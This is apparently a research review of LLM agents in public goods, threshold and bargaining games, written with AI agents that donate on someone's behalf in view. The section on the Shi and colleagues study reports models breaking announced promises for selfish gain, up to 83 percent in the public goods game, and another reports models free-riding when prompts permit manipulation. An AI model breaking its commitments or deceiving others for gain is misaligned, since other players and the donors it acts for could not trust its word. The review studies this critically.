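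The categories matter because some lies are harmless. In one of the six games, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. If a player has announced 5 and somebody else has announced 1, the player loses 7 points by keeping its promise. If it drops to 1 instead, it earns 1 point and the group's lowest effort stays the same, so the lie is win-win. In a game about a shared lake, a player who takes more fish than it announced may push the total catch over the limit. The lie is then sabotaging, because the lake collapses and everyone earns nothing, including the liar.

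The public goods game allows neither of these. Each player has 5 tokens and the multiplier is 1.5, so a player gains between 0.5 and 0.7 tokens for each token held back, depending on group size, while the other players together lose more than that. Giving less than announced is therefore always selfish, and giving more is always altruistic. The table's public goods figures are averages over the three group sizes.

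| Model | Promises broken, all six games | Promises broken, public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3 235B | 57% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5 nano | 56% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 29% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 55% |

The two averages are almost the same, but models with the same average over six games can differ widely in the public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B both broke 57 percent of their promises overall, but Qwen broke nearly twice as many as Claude in the public goods game. Every broken promise in that game was selfish.

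The figure of 83 percent is the maximum for selfish lies, because one of the six possible announcements is to give nothing, and a player can't give less than that. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B therefore broke essentially every promise they could gain by breaking. On average, the nine models broke about two-thirds of those promises. Across all the games, they took only 38 percent of their opportunities for a selfish lie, so the overall figure understates how often they lied in the public goods game.

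Qwen3 30B never broke a promise in the public goods game. In the effort game, it also kept its word in about 95 percent of the cases where a lie would have helped it and harmed nobody, so it may have been repeating the announced number rather than being honest.

The results depend heavily on the prompt, which told each model to maximize its payout. Shi and colleagues also assigned the promises instead of letting the models choose them, so that all the models faced the same choices. They expect that models would break their own promises too, which is plausible but untested. A model choosing its own promise might announce only what it intends to give. The game lasted one round, so breaking a promise had no later consequences.

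Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasons the models wrote for 20,428 lies on a five-point scale, from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about the deception. For most models, most lies scored low. They conclude that the models mostly optimize their payoffs without considering that they are breaking a promise. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have left out considerations that influenced its choice.

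In the public goods game in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, players could send private messages, publicly accuse free-riders and pledge an amount, though nothing forced them to honor the pledge. One of the six seats rotated among six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while cheaper models filled the other five. The study varied the multiplier, the stated reward and the framing, which ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it.

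How the prompt framed manipulation affected contributions about three times as much as the stated reward did and about seven times as much as the multiplier did. Grok 4 contributed all its tokens when the prompt forbade manipulation and only 4 percent when the prompt allowed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro contributed 0.3 percent when the prompt allowed manipulation. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 58 percent even when the prompt forbade it. The framing affected Claude Opus 4.7 the least of the six models.

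These figures measure how little the models gave, not how often they broke pledges. They show that the option to pledge didn't stop free-riding once the prompt permitted it. A donor's instructions to an agent may therefore matter more than whether the funding round asks for pledges.

### Rules that make contributing pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and prompted every model to maximize its own points. In the public goods game, three players each kept or contributed one unit, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each player earned 1.5 points if all contributed and 1 point if nobody did, while a lone free-rider earned 2.

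Without any mechanism, GPT-4o free-rode about 80 percent of the time in this game, and the newer models nearly always did, even those that played without reasoning. So playing without reasoning doesn't sustain contributions when models are prompted to seek individual points.

The first mechanism is repetition with the same partners. After each round, there is an 80 percent chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If everyone contributes until somebody stops, and nobody contributes after that, a player who keeps contributing can expect 7.5 points, compared with 6 for a player who free-rides from the start.

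Under the reputation mechanism, partners change every round, but players see what their new partners did in earlier rounds. In one version, they also see how those partners' earlier partners behaved. This helps a player judge whether somebody free-rode on a cooperative group or withheld cooperation from a known free-rider.

The third mechanism is mediation, which lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. A simple mediator could contribute for all three players if all three delegate, and for nobody otherwise. If the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 points by delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. A player who acts alone can't free-ride on the other two, because the mediator then contributes nothing for them.

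A contract changes the payoffs through payments between players. For example, each free-rider might owe 0.3 points to each of the other two players. Free-riding saves 0.5 points, but the payments total 0.6, so contributing becomes the better choice. The contract applies only if everyone accepts it. It avoids the second-order free-rider problem because the penalty is automatic and nobody has to pay to impose it.

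The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and the group chose a winner by approval voting. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

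| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain, equal mix of models | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts also did well in the public goods game, where 94 percent of those proposed made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did. Mediation was harder. Proposals from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were likely to fail, and the players agreed on a mediator less often than in the other games. GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

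Reputation was the weakest mechanism. In the public goods game, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode in 50 to 100 percent of first rounds, before anybody had a record. Across the games, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The models therefore had little to gain from building a good record. Extra information about earlier partners made the results slightly worse.

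In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, provided that the reputation mechanism includes the earlier partners' records. But Tewolde and colleagues note that it is also stable under each mechanism for everyone to free-ride, because a player gains nothing by contributing or signing if nobody else will. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well the models found the better outcome. Contracts may have been easiest because, once a good one is in force, a player's best choice no longer depends on what others will do.

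Selection had the opposite effect in *CoopEval* from the one Huynh and colleagues found in their threshold game. In that game, agents that gave less than their share earned more and could spread, because the rules let them profit from their partners' reliability. The mechanisms in *CoopEval* make exploitation unprofitable, so selection favors models that understand the rules. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3 30B earned the second most in the initial population but the second least after the population had changed. The simulation assumes that users know what each agent earns and switch accordingly, which real donors may not do.

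### What a funding round could use

An ordinary pledge in a funding round is like an announcement in the study by Shi and colleagues. An agent can break it without penalty, and an agent instructed to save money has a reason to do so. A platform can prevent this by taking the money when the agent makes the pledge, but that doesn't give a selfish agent any reason to pledge in the first place.

A binding pledge can be more effective if it depends on what others pledge. An agent could pledge 20 tokens, for example, and the platform would collect them only if three others signed the same pledge. This works like the mediator in *CoopEval*, since nobody can free-ride on the others' commitments. With thousands of donors, requiring everyone to sign would almost always fail, so the condition would have to be a minimum total instead.

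In Huynh and colleagues' threshold game, players lost their contributions when the group missed its target. A refund would let a player pledge its share without risking it, even if it doubted that the others would contribute. Some crowdfunding sites offer the same protection by charging donors only if a project reaches its goal. A refund doesn't remove the temptation to wait for others to reach the goal, and none of the experiments described here tested refunds with models.

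Public contribution records are easier to introduce, but the evidence for them is the least encouraging. *CoopEval*'s models hardly rewarded good records. In the experiment on unknown thresholds, groups whose members saw each other's contributions earned less than groups that saw only the total. Donors to a public project can't exclude a free-rider from its benefits, so a bad record has few consequences unless the organizer adds some, such as a lower match.

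Donors could also make contracts with each other, but the organizers of a funding round may not want them to. Paying another agent to contribute raises giving in a public goods game, where every token in the pool benefits everybody. In a round with matched donations, the same payment could bring matching money to a project that only the two agents' principals care about. Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation can also support collusion against people outside the agreement.

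## How far the game results can be trusted

The evidence does not yet support using these games to forecast how people will behave, or how AI agents will behave with somebody's money. Small models begin a public goods game much as people do and then diverge from them. Changing the format without changing the rules can alter contributions by a fifth of the endowment. In the one large study that compared play with performance in another kind of task, models that gave more to the public good scored lower on two of three measures.

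### Starting like people and ending differently

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* makes the most direct comparison with human data. Its author, Raad Bin Tareaf, built a set of tests called SILICA and ran twelve downloadable models through it. One of its five games is a public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each, ten rounds and an MPCR of 0.4, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

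Bin Tareaf used published human averages as benchmarks and set in advance how far a model could differ from them and still count as a match. For public goods, the benchmarks were contributions of 50 percent of the endowment in the first round and 15 percent in the last, with a margin of 10 percentage points either way. A model passed only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for its difference from people lay inside that margin. An ordinary significance test is easier to pass, because a model may appear to match people when the experiment is too small and noisy to detect a difference.

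The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the endowment, over 30 runs for each model. The twelfth model finished only one run of this game.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 50 | 15 |
| Simple conditional-cooperation program | 48 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57 | 79 |
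| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 50 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 |
| Phi-3 mini | 53 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 |

Eight of the eleven models passed in the first round, but none did in the last. Qwen3 32B was the only model whose contributions declined, and they could fall by only 3 tokens. A simple program that gives more when others give more came closer to the human path than any of the language models.

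Even the first-round agreement is weaker than it looks. Qwen3 14B and Qwen 1.5 7B averaged half the endowment with almost no variation between runs, so nearly every agent must have given 10 tokens. Among people, an average of half comes from a mixture of full contributors, free-riders and people in between. A group in which two players give 20 tokens and two give nothing has the same average as one in which all four give 10. But in the mixed group, conditional cooperators see that others gave less than they did and cut back. Nobody has that reason to cut back when all four give the same amount, which may partly explain why these models' contributions don't fall.

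SILICA also has a version with punishment, in which a player pays 1 token to remove 3 from another player. Punishment raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's human groups. Across the models, agents punished in a median of 97 percent of runs, and final-round contributions fell for four of the nine models with enough data, by up to 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most for the models that spent the most on punishment.

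Median spending on punishment was 2.5 tokens per agent per round, and the targets lost another 7.5, so punishment on that scale destroys about 10 tokens per agent per round. A group that goes from giving nothing to giving everything gains only 12 per agent, so this much punishment would cancel most of the benefit even if it worked.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. But the correlation between punishment and lower contributions could also arise if contributions fell for some other reason, giving agents more free-riders to punish. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change. Without punishment, one of them always gave everything and the other always gave half, so no agent stood out as a target. A better test would check whether punished agents gave less in the next round than unpunished agents that had contributed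 the same amount.

These models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Only one was trained to reason, and it was run only once. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading commercial models.

### Matching the direction of an effect

Models look more like people when researchers compare how a change in the game affects giving, rather than how much is given. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025), agents built on GPT-4o mini played one-round games modeled on human experiments. People had contributed 60 percent when a game was called the "Teamwork Game" and 40 percent when the same game was called the "Taxation Game". The agents also gave more in the "Teamwork Game", and the gap was larger than it was for people. Making contributions public raised the agents' average from about 35 to 60 percent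 of the endowment, while a review of human studies put the increase at about 6 points.

The researchers conclude that policymakers could use simulations to predict the direction of an effect but not its size. But random guessing gets the direction right half the time, and a model can do better just by associating "teamwork" with giving and "taxation" with reluctance. The size often decides whether a measure is worth its cost. A charity that published its donors' names expecting a gain of 25 points, for example, might not find it worthwhile if the gain were only 6.

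Matching the whole distribution of contributions is harder still, and often matters more. Suppose a project needs at least three of four members to give 10 tokens or more. It succeeds if all four give 10 and fails if two give 20 and two give nothing, although the average is 10 in both cases. A simulation with the right average, or the right change in the average, could still get the outcome wrong.

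The evidence for the direction is also weak. The comparison of public and private contributions had five games per condition. The reported p-value of 0.016 is consistent with a test that treats the 20 agents in each condition as independent, but agents in the public games were not independent, because they heard earlier contributions before choosing their own. When Sreedhar and colleagues ran five rounds, contributions fell from 75 to 55 percent in the "Teamwork Game" and rose from 30 to 45 percent in the "Taxation Game". The overall average hardly changed, so the decline usually seen in human groups was missing here too.

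In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) came closer to human results by using base models, which are models not yet trained to act as helpful assistants. They had the models generate long life stories through interviews, then matched the resulting characters to real participants by demographics. Each character played a dictator game or a trust game with a partner from its own political party or the rival one.

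In a 2019 dictator experiment, people gave 2.40 more on average to partners from their own party, and the simulated participants gave 2.38 more. This match required prompts that stated the year of the experiment and kept the character consistent; without such prompts, the simulated gap was 1.14. In the simulation of an earlier experiment, the gap was again about right, at 0.72 compared with 0.67 among people, but the simulated Republicans gave 23 percent more to fellow Republicans and 32 percent more to Democrats than the real ones had.

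The success of base models is of limited use for predicting how delegates will behave, because a donor would use an assistant. Developers' later training replaces the base model's wide range of human voices with that one assistant.

### Rewording the same game

Bin Tareaf tested how much the presentation matters by separating changes of form from changes of content. Changes of form present the same information differently, such as by describing the agent's persona in a table instead of a sentence, or by listing the two actions in the opposite order. Changes of content include a selfish persona, a moral framing, a shorter memory and an instruction to reason step by step. Across three of the games, changes of form altered behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content did so in 56 of 111.

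It can be reasonable for an agent to respond to the content of its prompt, since one with a selfish persona ought to give less, but responding to the prompt's form is harder to justify. In the public goods game, putting the persona in a table raised Qwen 2.5 7B's contributions by 21 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points. A similar order effect may have affected experiments such as Li and Shirado's, which always listed contributing first. The figure of 8 in 71 may also be too low, because each altered version had only 10 runs and the correction for many comparisons made moderate shifts hard to detect.

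A ranking of models by generosity may not hold in another laboratory. Teo's experiment and SILICA's had the same rules, and both tested Qwen 2.5 at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the final round of Teo's experiment, the smaller model gave 15.6 tokens and the larger gave 12.5. In SILICA, the smaller gave 9.6 and the larger gave 15.8. The prompts and software settings differed, and nobody has isolated which difference caused the reversal.

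*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, however, offers some evidence that rewording prompts has little effect. In it, 41 downloadable models played six games with two versions of the prompts. On a scale from 0 for the group's best outcome to 1 for the selfish one, the average difference between the versions was only 0.007. But this average could hide larger effects on individual models, since a rewording that raises one model's contributions by 21 points and lowers another's by 21 has an average effect of zero.

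The public goods game prompts printed in that paper are also inconsistent. One version splits the group's pool among eight members (an MPCR of 0.25) and the other among five (0.4). If the models received those texts, the comparison changed the incentive as well as the wording, and the models barely reacted to either change. But the difference may be a misprint.

The largest effect of wording comes from a voting experiment. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose between options A and B, 20 times for each of two wordings. Anyone who chose A would survive, but anyone who chose B would survive only if enough others also chose B. When told that A was safe and that B could be fatal, the models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials. When told that everyone would survive if a majority chose B and that B's supporters would die if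 a majority chose A, they chose B in 68.8 percent of trials.

The two wordings lead to the same outcomes, except that the second doesn't cover an exact tie. But only the first states that A is always safe, and some models may have failed to work this out from the second. Models that showed their reasoning chose B in 25 percent of trials with the second wording, compared with 81 percent for the rest, which supports this explanation. The two groups contain different models, though, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The effect of the wording also varied widely between developers. Mistral's models went from 0 to 100 percent, while DeepSeek's went from 25 to 35 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

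This vote involved no money, and models have no life to lose, but it resembles a pledge to a project with a funding threshold, where a single contribution achieves nothing by itself. A platform that warns donors their money is wasted if the project misses its goal might get different decisions from one that says everyone benefits if the goal is met. The language of the prompt can matter too. In the multiplier experiment by Huynh and colleagues, results differed between English and Vietnamese.

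People are also sensitive to instructions, and Moon and colleagues used their simulations to estimate how much. The two human dictator experiments they reproduced differed in year, instructions and recruitment. In simulations of all eight combinations, changing the instructions widened the partisan gap by 1.18, changing the year widened it by 0.40, and changing the participants made almost no difference. The later experiment's instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the partner's party. The simulations suggest that wording caused much of what had looked like growing hostility between parties. Human data exist for only two of the eight combinations, so this still has to be tested with people.

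### Contamination

Contamination means that a test or its published results were in the model's training data, so the model may have memorized them. Asking a model whether it recognizes a game isn't enough to tell whether contamination affected its play, because recognition didn't predict how a model played in SILICA.

A better test changes the payoffs so that the well-known result is no longer the profitable one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A model that calculates should now reject every offer below 40, while one that repeats the human pattern should reject only those below about 33 and so accept the offers of 33 and 37 points.

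Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3 32B rejected offers of 30 or less and accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human pattern. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40, so it seems neither to have remembered the human pattern nor to have calculated the payoffs. An average rejection rate would not have distinguished these cases.

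There was another sign of recall in the prisoner's dilemma. When Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the best choice in every round, Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of final rounds. Defecting at the end is the textbook advice for the original game, but the new payoffs didn't reward it.

A result that looks memorized can also come from the design of the experiment. In SILICA's naming game, 24 agents meet in pairs and try to settle on a shared name. Initially, all the agents saw the same ten names in the same order, and six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. Bin Tareaf at first attributed this to recall of the published experiment. Giving each agent its own shuffled list revealed a real process of negotiation, in which five of the six models needed 75 to 129 interactions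 and the sixth reached agreement in only two of three runs.

SILICA's article describes no public goods game with altered payoffs, but one would be easy to build. With four players and a multiplier of 5, each token contributed returns 1.25 tokens to the giver, so even a selfish player should give everything. A model repeating the textbook answer for the standard game would give nothing, and one imitating published human data would start by giving about half and give less in later rounds. Huynh and colleagues' threshold games with no risk of catastrophe were a similar check.

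Memorization alone can't explain the public goods results in SILICA. The decline in human contributions is as well documented as the first-round average of about half the endowment, so a model repeating the literature should reproduce the decline too. Half may be an easy compromise for a model that hasn't been told what to aim for.

### From games to other tasks

Even a stable, uncontaminated result would matter little for delegation if models behaved differently outside games. Zhang and colleagues found that one internal adjustment to a model changed its giving in several games, which suggests that its giving in those games has some common cause. *Cooperative Profiles* tests whether a model's play in six games predicts how well teams of that model do scientific work.

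Each simulated project had four teams of two or three agents, which prepared data, built a statistical model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The teams shared one budget, which shrank with every piece of text they read or wrote. The researchers ran 17,388 projects. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

The next table shows how the scores differed when a model was one standard deviation higher on a game measure, after adjusting for size, benchmark scores and the other games.

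| Higher value in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to the group's pool, public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets the result | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Withdrawals, when members' quality is multiplied | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from a shared resource, with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

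In the public goods game, models that gave more to their group produced less accurate and less complete reports, though of higher quality. This mostly contradicts the researchers' conclusion that cooperative models produce better reports. The multiplied-quality results don't clearly support that conclusion either, because withdrawing more is not always less cooperative. A team member who withdraws nothing reduces the team's output to zero, and the group does best when each member withdraws about 6 of a possible 10 units.

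The estimates are also less certain than they appear. A model's game scores are the same in all its projects, so the analysis compares only 41 models, however many projects each one ran. It fits eleven characteristics of those models at once and includes no term for other differences between them, which makes the reported margins of error too narrow. The two shared-resource games are nearly the same, yet their estimated effects on quality are large and opposite, which often happens when an analysis tries to separate closely related measures. When the researchers estimated game behavior and project results in separate steps, both effects shrank considerably, and the link between public goods giving and completeness weakened from −0.268 to −0.172.

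Another reason not to apply these results to donations is that the agents on the science teams shared a budget but could not keep what they left unspent. A model that did badly had nothing to gain by holding back, so it was probably wasteful or poorly organized. A donating agent instructed to protect its principal's money can gain by giving less.

### What a test of a donating agent should report

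Bin Tareaf would call a finding transferable only if it matched human data within the preset margin, survived rewording and arose in the same way as it does among people. No finding from the five games met all three conditions. The human average is also the wrong benchmark for an agent that donates on someone's behalf, because the donor wants it to follow instructions, whatever other people would give. Researchers testing such an agent should therefore publish the exact instruction and include cases where the right donation is known. For example, if a donor asks for money to go only where it will make a difference, the agent should give nothing to a project that has already raised all it can use.

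The report should give the full spread of donations as well as the average. An agent that gives $50 every time is very different from one that gives $100 half the time and nothing otherwise, though both average $50. The report should also name the model's version and date, its settings, and any tools the agent could use. The developers' next update to the model would be a reason to run the test again.

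Rewording a prompt without changing its instruction or facts should leave donations nearly unchanged, and researchers should state beforehand how large a difference they would accept. Small samples can't establish that donations are nearly unchanged. If an agent donates about half the time, 100 runs with each of two wordings leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 runs with each wording. If the agents interact, the test needs that many groups rather than that many agents.

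Researchers should give the same agent the same decision twice, once as a described game and once with a working payment tool and someone's real money. Comparing its choices would show how well game results predict actual donations.

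## What happens when people delegate contributions to a machine

People who delegate their contributions to a machine mostly choose or program one that cooperates. Whether delegating helps the group is less certain. In one laboratory experiment, groups that delegated reached a shared target more often than groups that played for themselves. In a larger follow-up, delegating groups did no better under one set of rules and much worse under another. Both experiments used simple programs with fixed rules. The evidence on people and language models comes from a bargaining game and a two-player dilemma.

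### Choosing a program to play

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the threshold game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. Six people had ten rounds to collect 120 units. If they failed, they had a 90 percent chance of losing everything they had kept.

In the first delegation condition, each participant made a single decision, which was to choose one of five programs to play all ten rounds:

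- Three programs always gave the same amount, which was 0, 2 or 4 units.
- The compensator contributed only if the other five players had given 10 units or less in the last round.
- The reciprocator contributed only if they had given 10 units or more.

Five players give a total of 10 units a round when each contributes an equal share. All the programs stopped giving once the group's contributions reached 120 units. The researchers labeled the programs only with letters, so that names wouldn't make some sound fairer than others. Participants could watch their agent play but couldn't change it.

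In the second condition, participants built an agent by setting five numbers: its first contribution, a threshold for what the others gave in the previous round, and its contributions when the others gave more than, exactly or less than that threshold. In the third condition, three people played alongside three agents taken from successful groups in the second, without knowing which players were agents.

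| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six agents chosen from the five programs | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents that participants had programmed | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The samples are small. In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 human groups. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if delegation had no effect. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to play or to delegate.

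In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), the preprint of the same study, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues report that participants most often chose the compensator and the program that always gave 2. Fewer chose to give nothing than a model fitted to human play had predicted. Among the 48 people who programmed their own agent, 31 percent made one that always gave 2, and 41 percent made one that gave more when others gave less. Only 8 percent made one that never gave. Most participants said they wanted to give the group the best chance of success rather than benefit themselves.

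These choices are weaker evidence of generosity than they seem. At a risk of 90 percent, a selfish player who expects the others to pay their shares should pay too, so personal and common interests largely coincide. People might choose different programs in an ordinary public goods game, where those interests conflict. The compensator also suits a player who is happy to let others pay, since it gives nothing when the others give more than their share.

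### Why committing in advance can help

People who play for themselves can react to each round. Someone who sees a low contribution may feel betrayed and stop giving, while someone who expects the others to make up the difference may wait too long to contribute. Either reaction can leave the group short by the last round. Participants who delegated couldn't act on such impulses during the game, so Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe delegation as a commitment device, an arrangement that holds people to a plan.

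Choosing a program in the collective-risk experiment committed only the person who chose it. Nobody knew in advance which programs the others had chosen, so a cooperative choice couldn't encourage anyone else to make one. Domingos and colleagues suggest that announcing the choices might raise success further, as pledges do. The mediators in *CoopEval*, by contrast, work partly because everyone knows their rules, so one player's decision to delegate can make it worthwhile for another to do the same.

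People may not need a machine to behave more fairly. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Celso de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly through programmed agents than in direct play. They behaved the same way when they stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, much as Fischbacher and Gächter's students did with their tables. If the benefit comes from deciding early, a language model that makes a fresh decision each round may not provide it, because the person delegating has committed only to using the model, not to any particular response to a disappointing round.

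### Programs that miss the target

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger online experiment with 460 people in groups of four. Each person started with 40 coins, and the group had ten rounds to collect 80. If the group failed, its members faced a 50 percent risk of losing their remaining coins. Some people played for themselves and others programmed an agent. In both cases, members of some groups could contribute 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, while members of other groups could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4.

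The program set a response to each possible average contribution by the others in the previous round. It could also switch to a second set of responses once the group had collected an amount that the participant chose. After the game, everybody played a second, unannounced game with the same group, and those with agents could reprogram them.

With five possible contributions, 91 percent of the groups that played for themselves reached the target in each game, compared with about half of the delegating groups. With three possible contributions, success rates did not differ significantly, although delegating groups contributed more, averaging 92 coins in the first game and 80 in the second.

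Groups can average 80 coins even if many of them fail, because some collect too much and others too little. Suppose three agents give 2 coins in the first round and a fourth gives 1, and each then copies the others' average, rounded to a whole number. All four give 2 from the second round on. The group ends with 79 coins, one short of the target, and its members keep about 10 each on average. They would have kept an average of 20 if they had reached the target exactly, or if nobody had given anything. A person playing by hand could have added the missing coin in the last round.

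Participants who delegated raised their contributions in the second game much more if their group had missed the target in the first game than if it had succeeded. Among groups that played for themselves, those that failed the first game gave less in the second than those that succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may treat a low contribution as a programming mistake instead of a betrayal, or that they decide more calmly because they decide in advance. But only seven of the self-playing groups failed the first game, so the contrast is based on few cases.

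The two experiments differed in group size, risk and setting, so nobody can say which difference removed the advantage of delegation. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2024) uses an evolutionary model of delegation, in which strategies that earn more become more common. According to a review of such work, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo et al., 2026), the model separates mistakes made during play from mistakes made in choosing or programming an agent. In the model, when people could either delegate or play for themselves, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run. That result fits the first experiment better than the second, where people playing round by round could correct their errors.

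### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave people help from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a bargaining game. Three players hold colored chips that are worth different amounts to each of them, and each player knows only their own values. They take turns proposing a trade, which the other two can accept or decline. The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of help. As an adviser, the model suggested a move; as a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted; and as a delegate, it moved without asking for approval. Players could ignore the help on any turn, and they earned a bonus for profitable trades.

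The next table shows the results. Groups of people without AI achieved a total gain that was 0.537 of the largest possible, and the last column shows the change from that share.

| Help available | Preferred for future games | Offers made with AI | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | 55% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21 percent of participants wanted no AI. Many who preferred the adviser said they liked to stay in control. The instructions didn't mention that the model traded better than people in simulations, so participants had no particular reason to trust a delegate with their bonus.

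The evidence for the delegate's effect is weaker than the paper's abstract implies by calling it significant. Correcting for the three kinds of help tested raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.10. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. An increase of 0.084 would also take groups to about 0.62, although people delegated only about half of their offers and groups made up entirely of AI agents reached only 0.595 in simulation. Chance or differences between the participants may therefore explain part of the increase.

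Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to people changing or ignoring good advice. Participants changed 29 percent of the adviser's offers before submitting them, making the trade smaller in 49 percent of those cases and larger in 37 percent. About 70 percent of those who consulted the coach kept their original offer. Yet accepted offers made with the adviser created almost as much value as the delegate's (3.20 versus 3.29 points per trade). The difference was larger for offers people made without help, which created 3.11 points in games with a delegate and 2.68 in games with an adviser, and people's changes to the AI's offers don't directly explain that difference.

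People who never used the delegate for an offer gained at least as much as those who did. Their average individual score was 0.218, compared with 0.201 for users and 0.179 in groups without AI. This doesn't prove that non-users benefited from other people's delegates, because better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves. But there is no sign that users gained at their expense.

In bargaining, a trade needs the other side's consent, so even an agent that pursues only its principal's gain has to offer its partner something. Public goods games lack this protection because the other players cannot refuse an agent that contributes nothing.

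### How people treat a machine partner

If some donors delegate and others don't, the result also depends on how people respond to the agents. In the mixed groups of Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 12 of the 15 people whose groups failed thought the humans had contributed more, but the agents had given slightly more. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people, even though they expected the machines to be just as cooperative. They also describe an evolutionary model in which people gave less when the agents around them were cooperative enough. An agent that gives generously whatever others do may therefore lead human donors to give less.

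A conversation may prevent some of this. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, they earned 30 points each, and if both defected, they earned 17 each. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

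People who knew they were playing a language model cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't communicate with it. That rose to 84 percent when they could chat with it before the first round of each game, and to 85 percent when they could chat before every round.

The conversation may have helped people see that cooperating with the model was in their own interest. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round and mostly played tit-for-tat afterwards. Against that strategy, a player who always cooperates can expect 150 points from a game of average length, while one who always defects can expect about 105.

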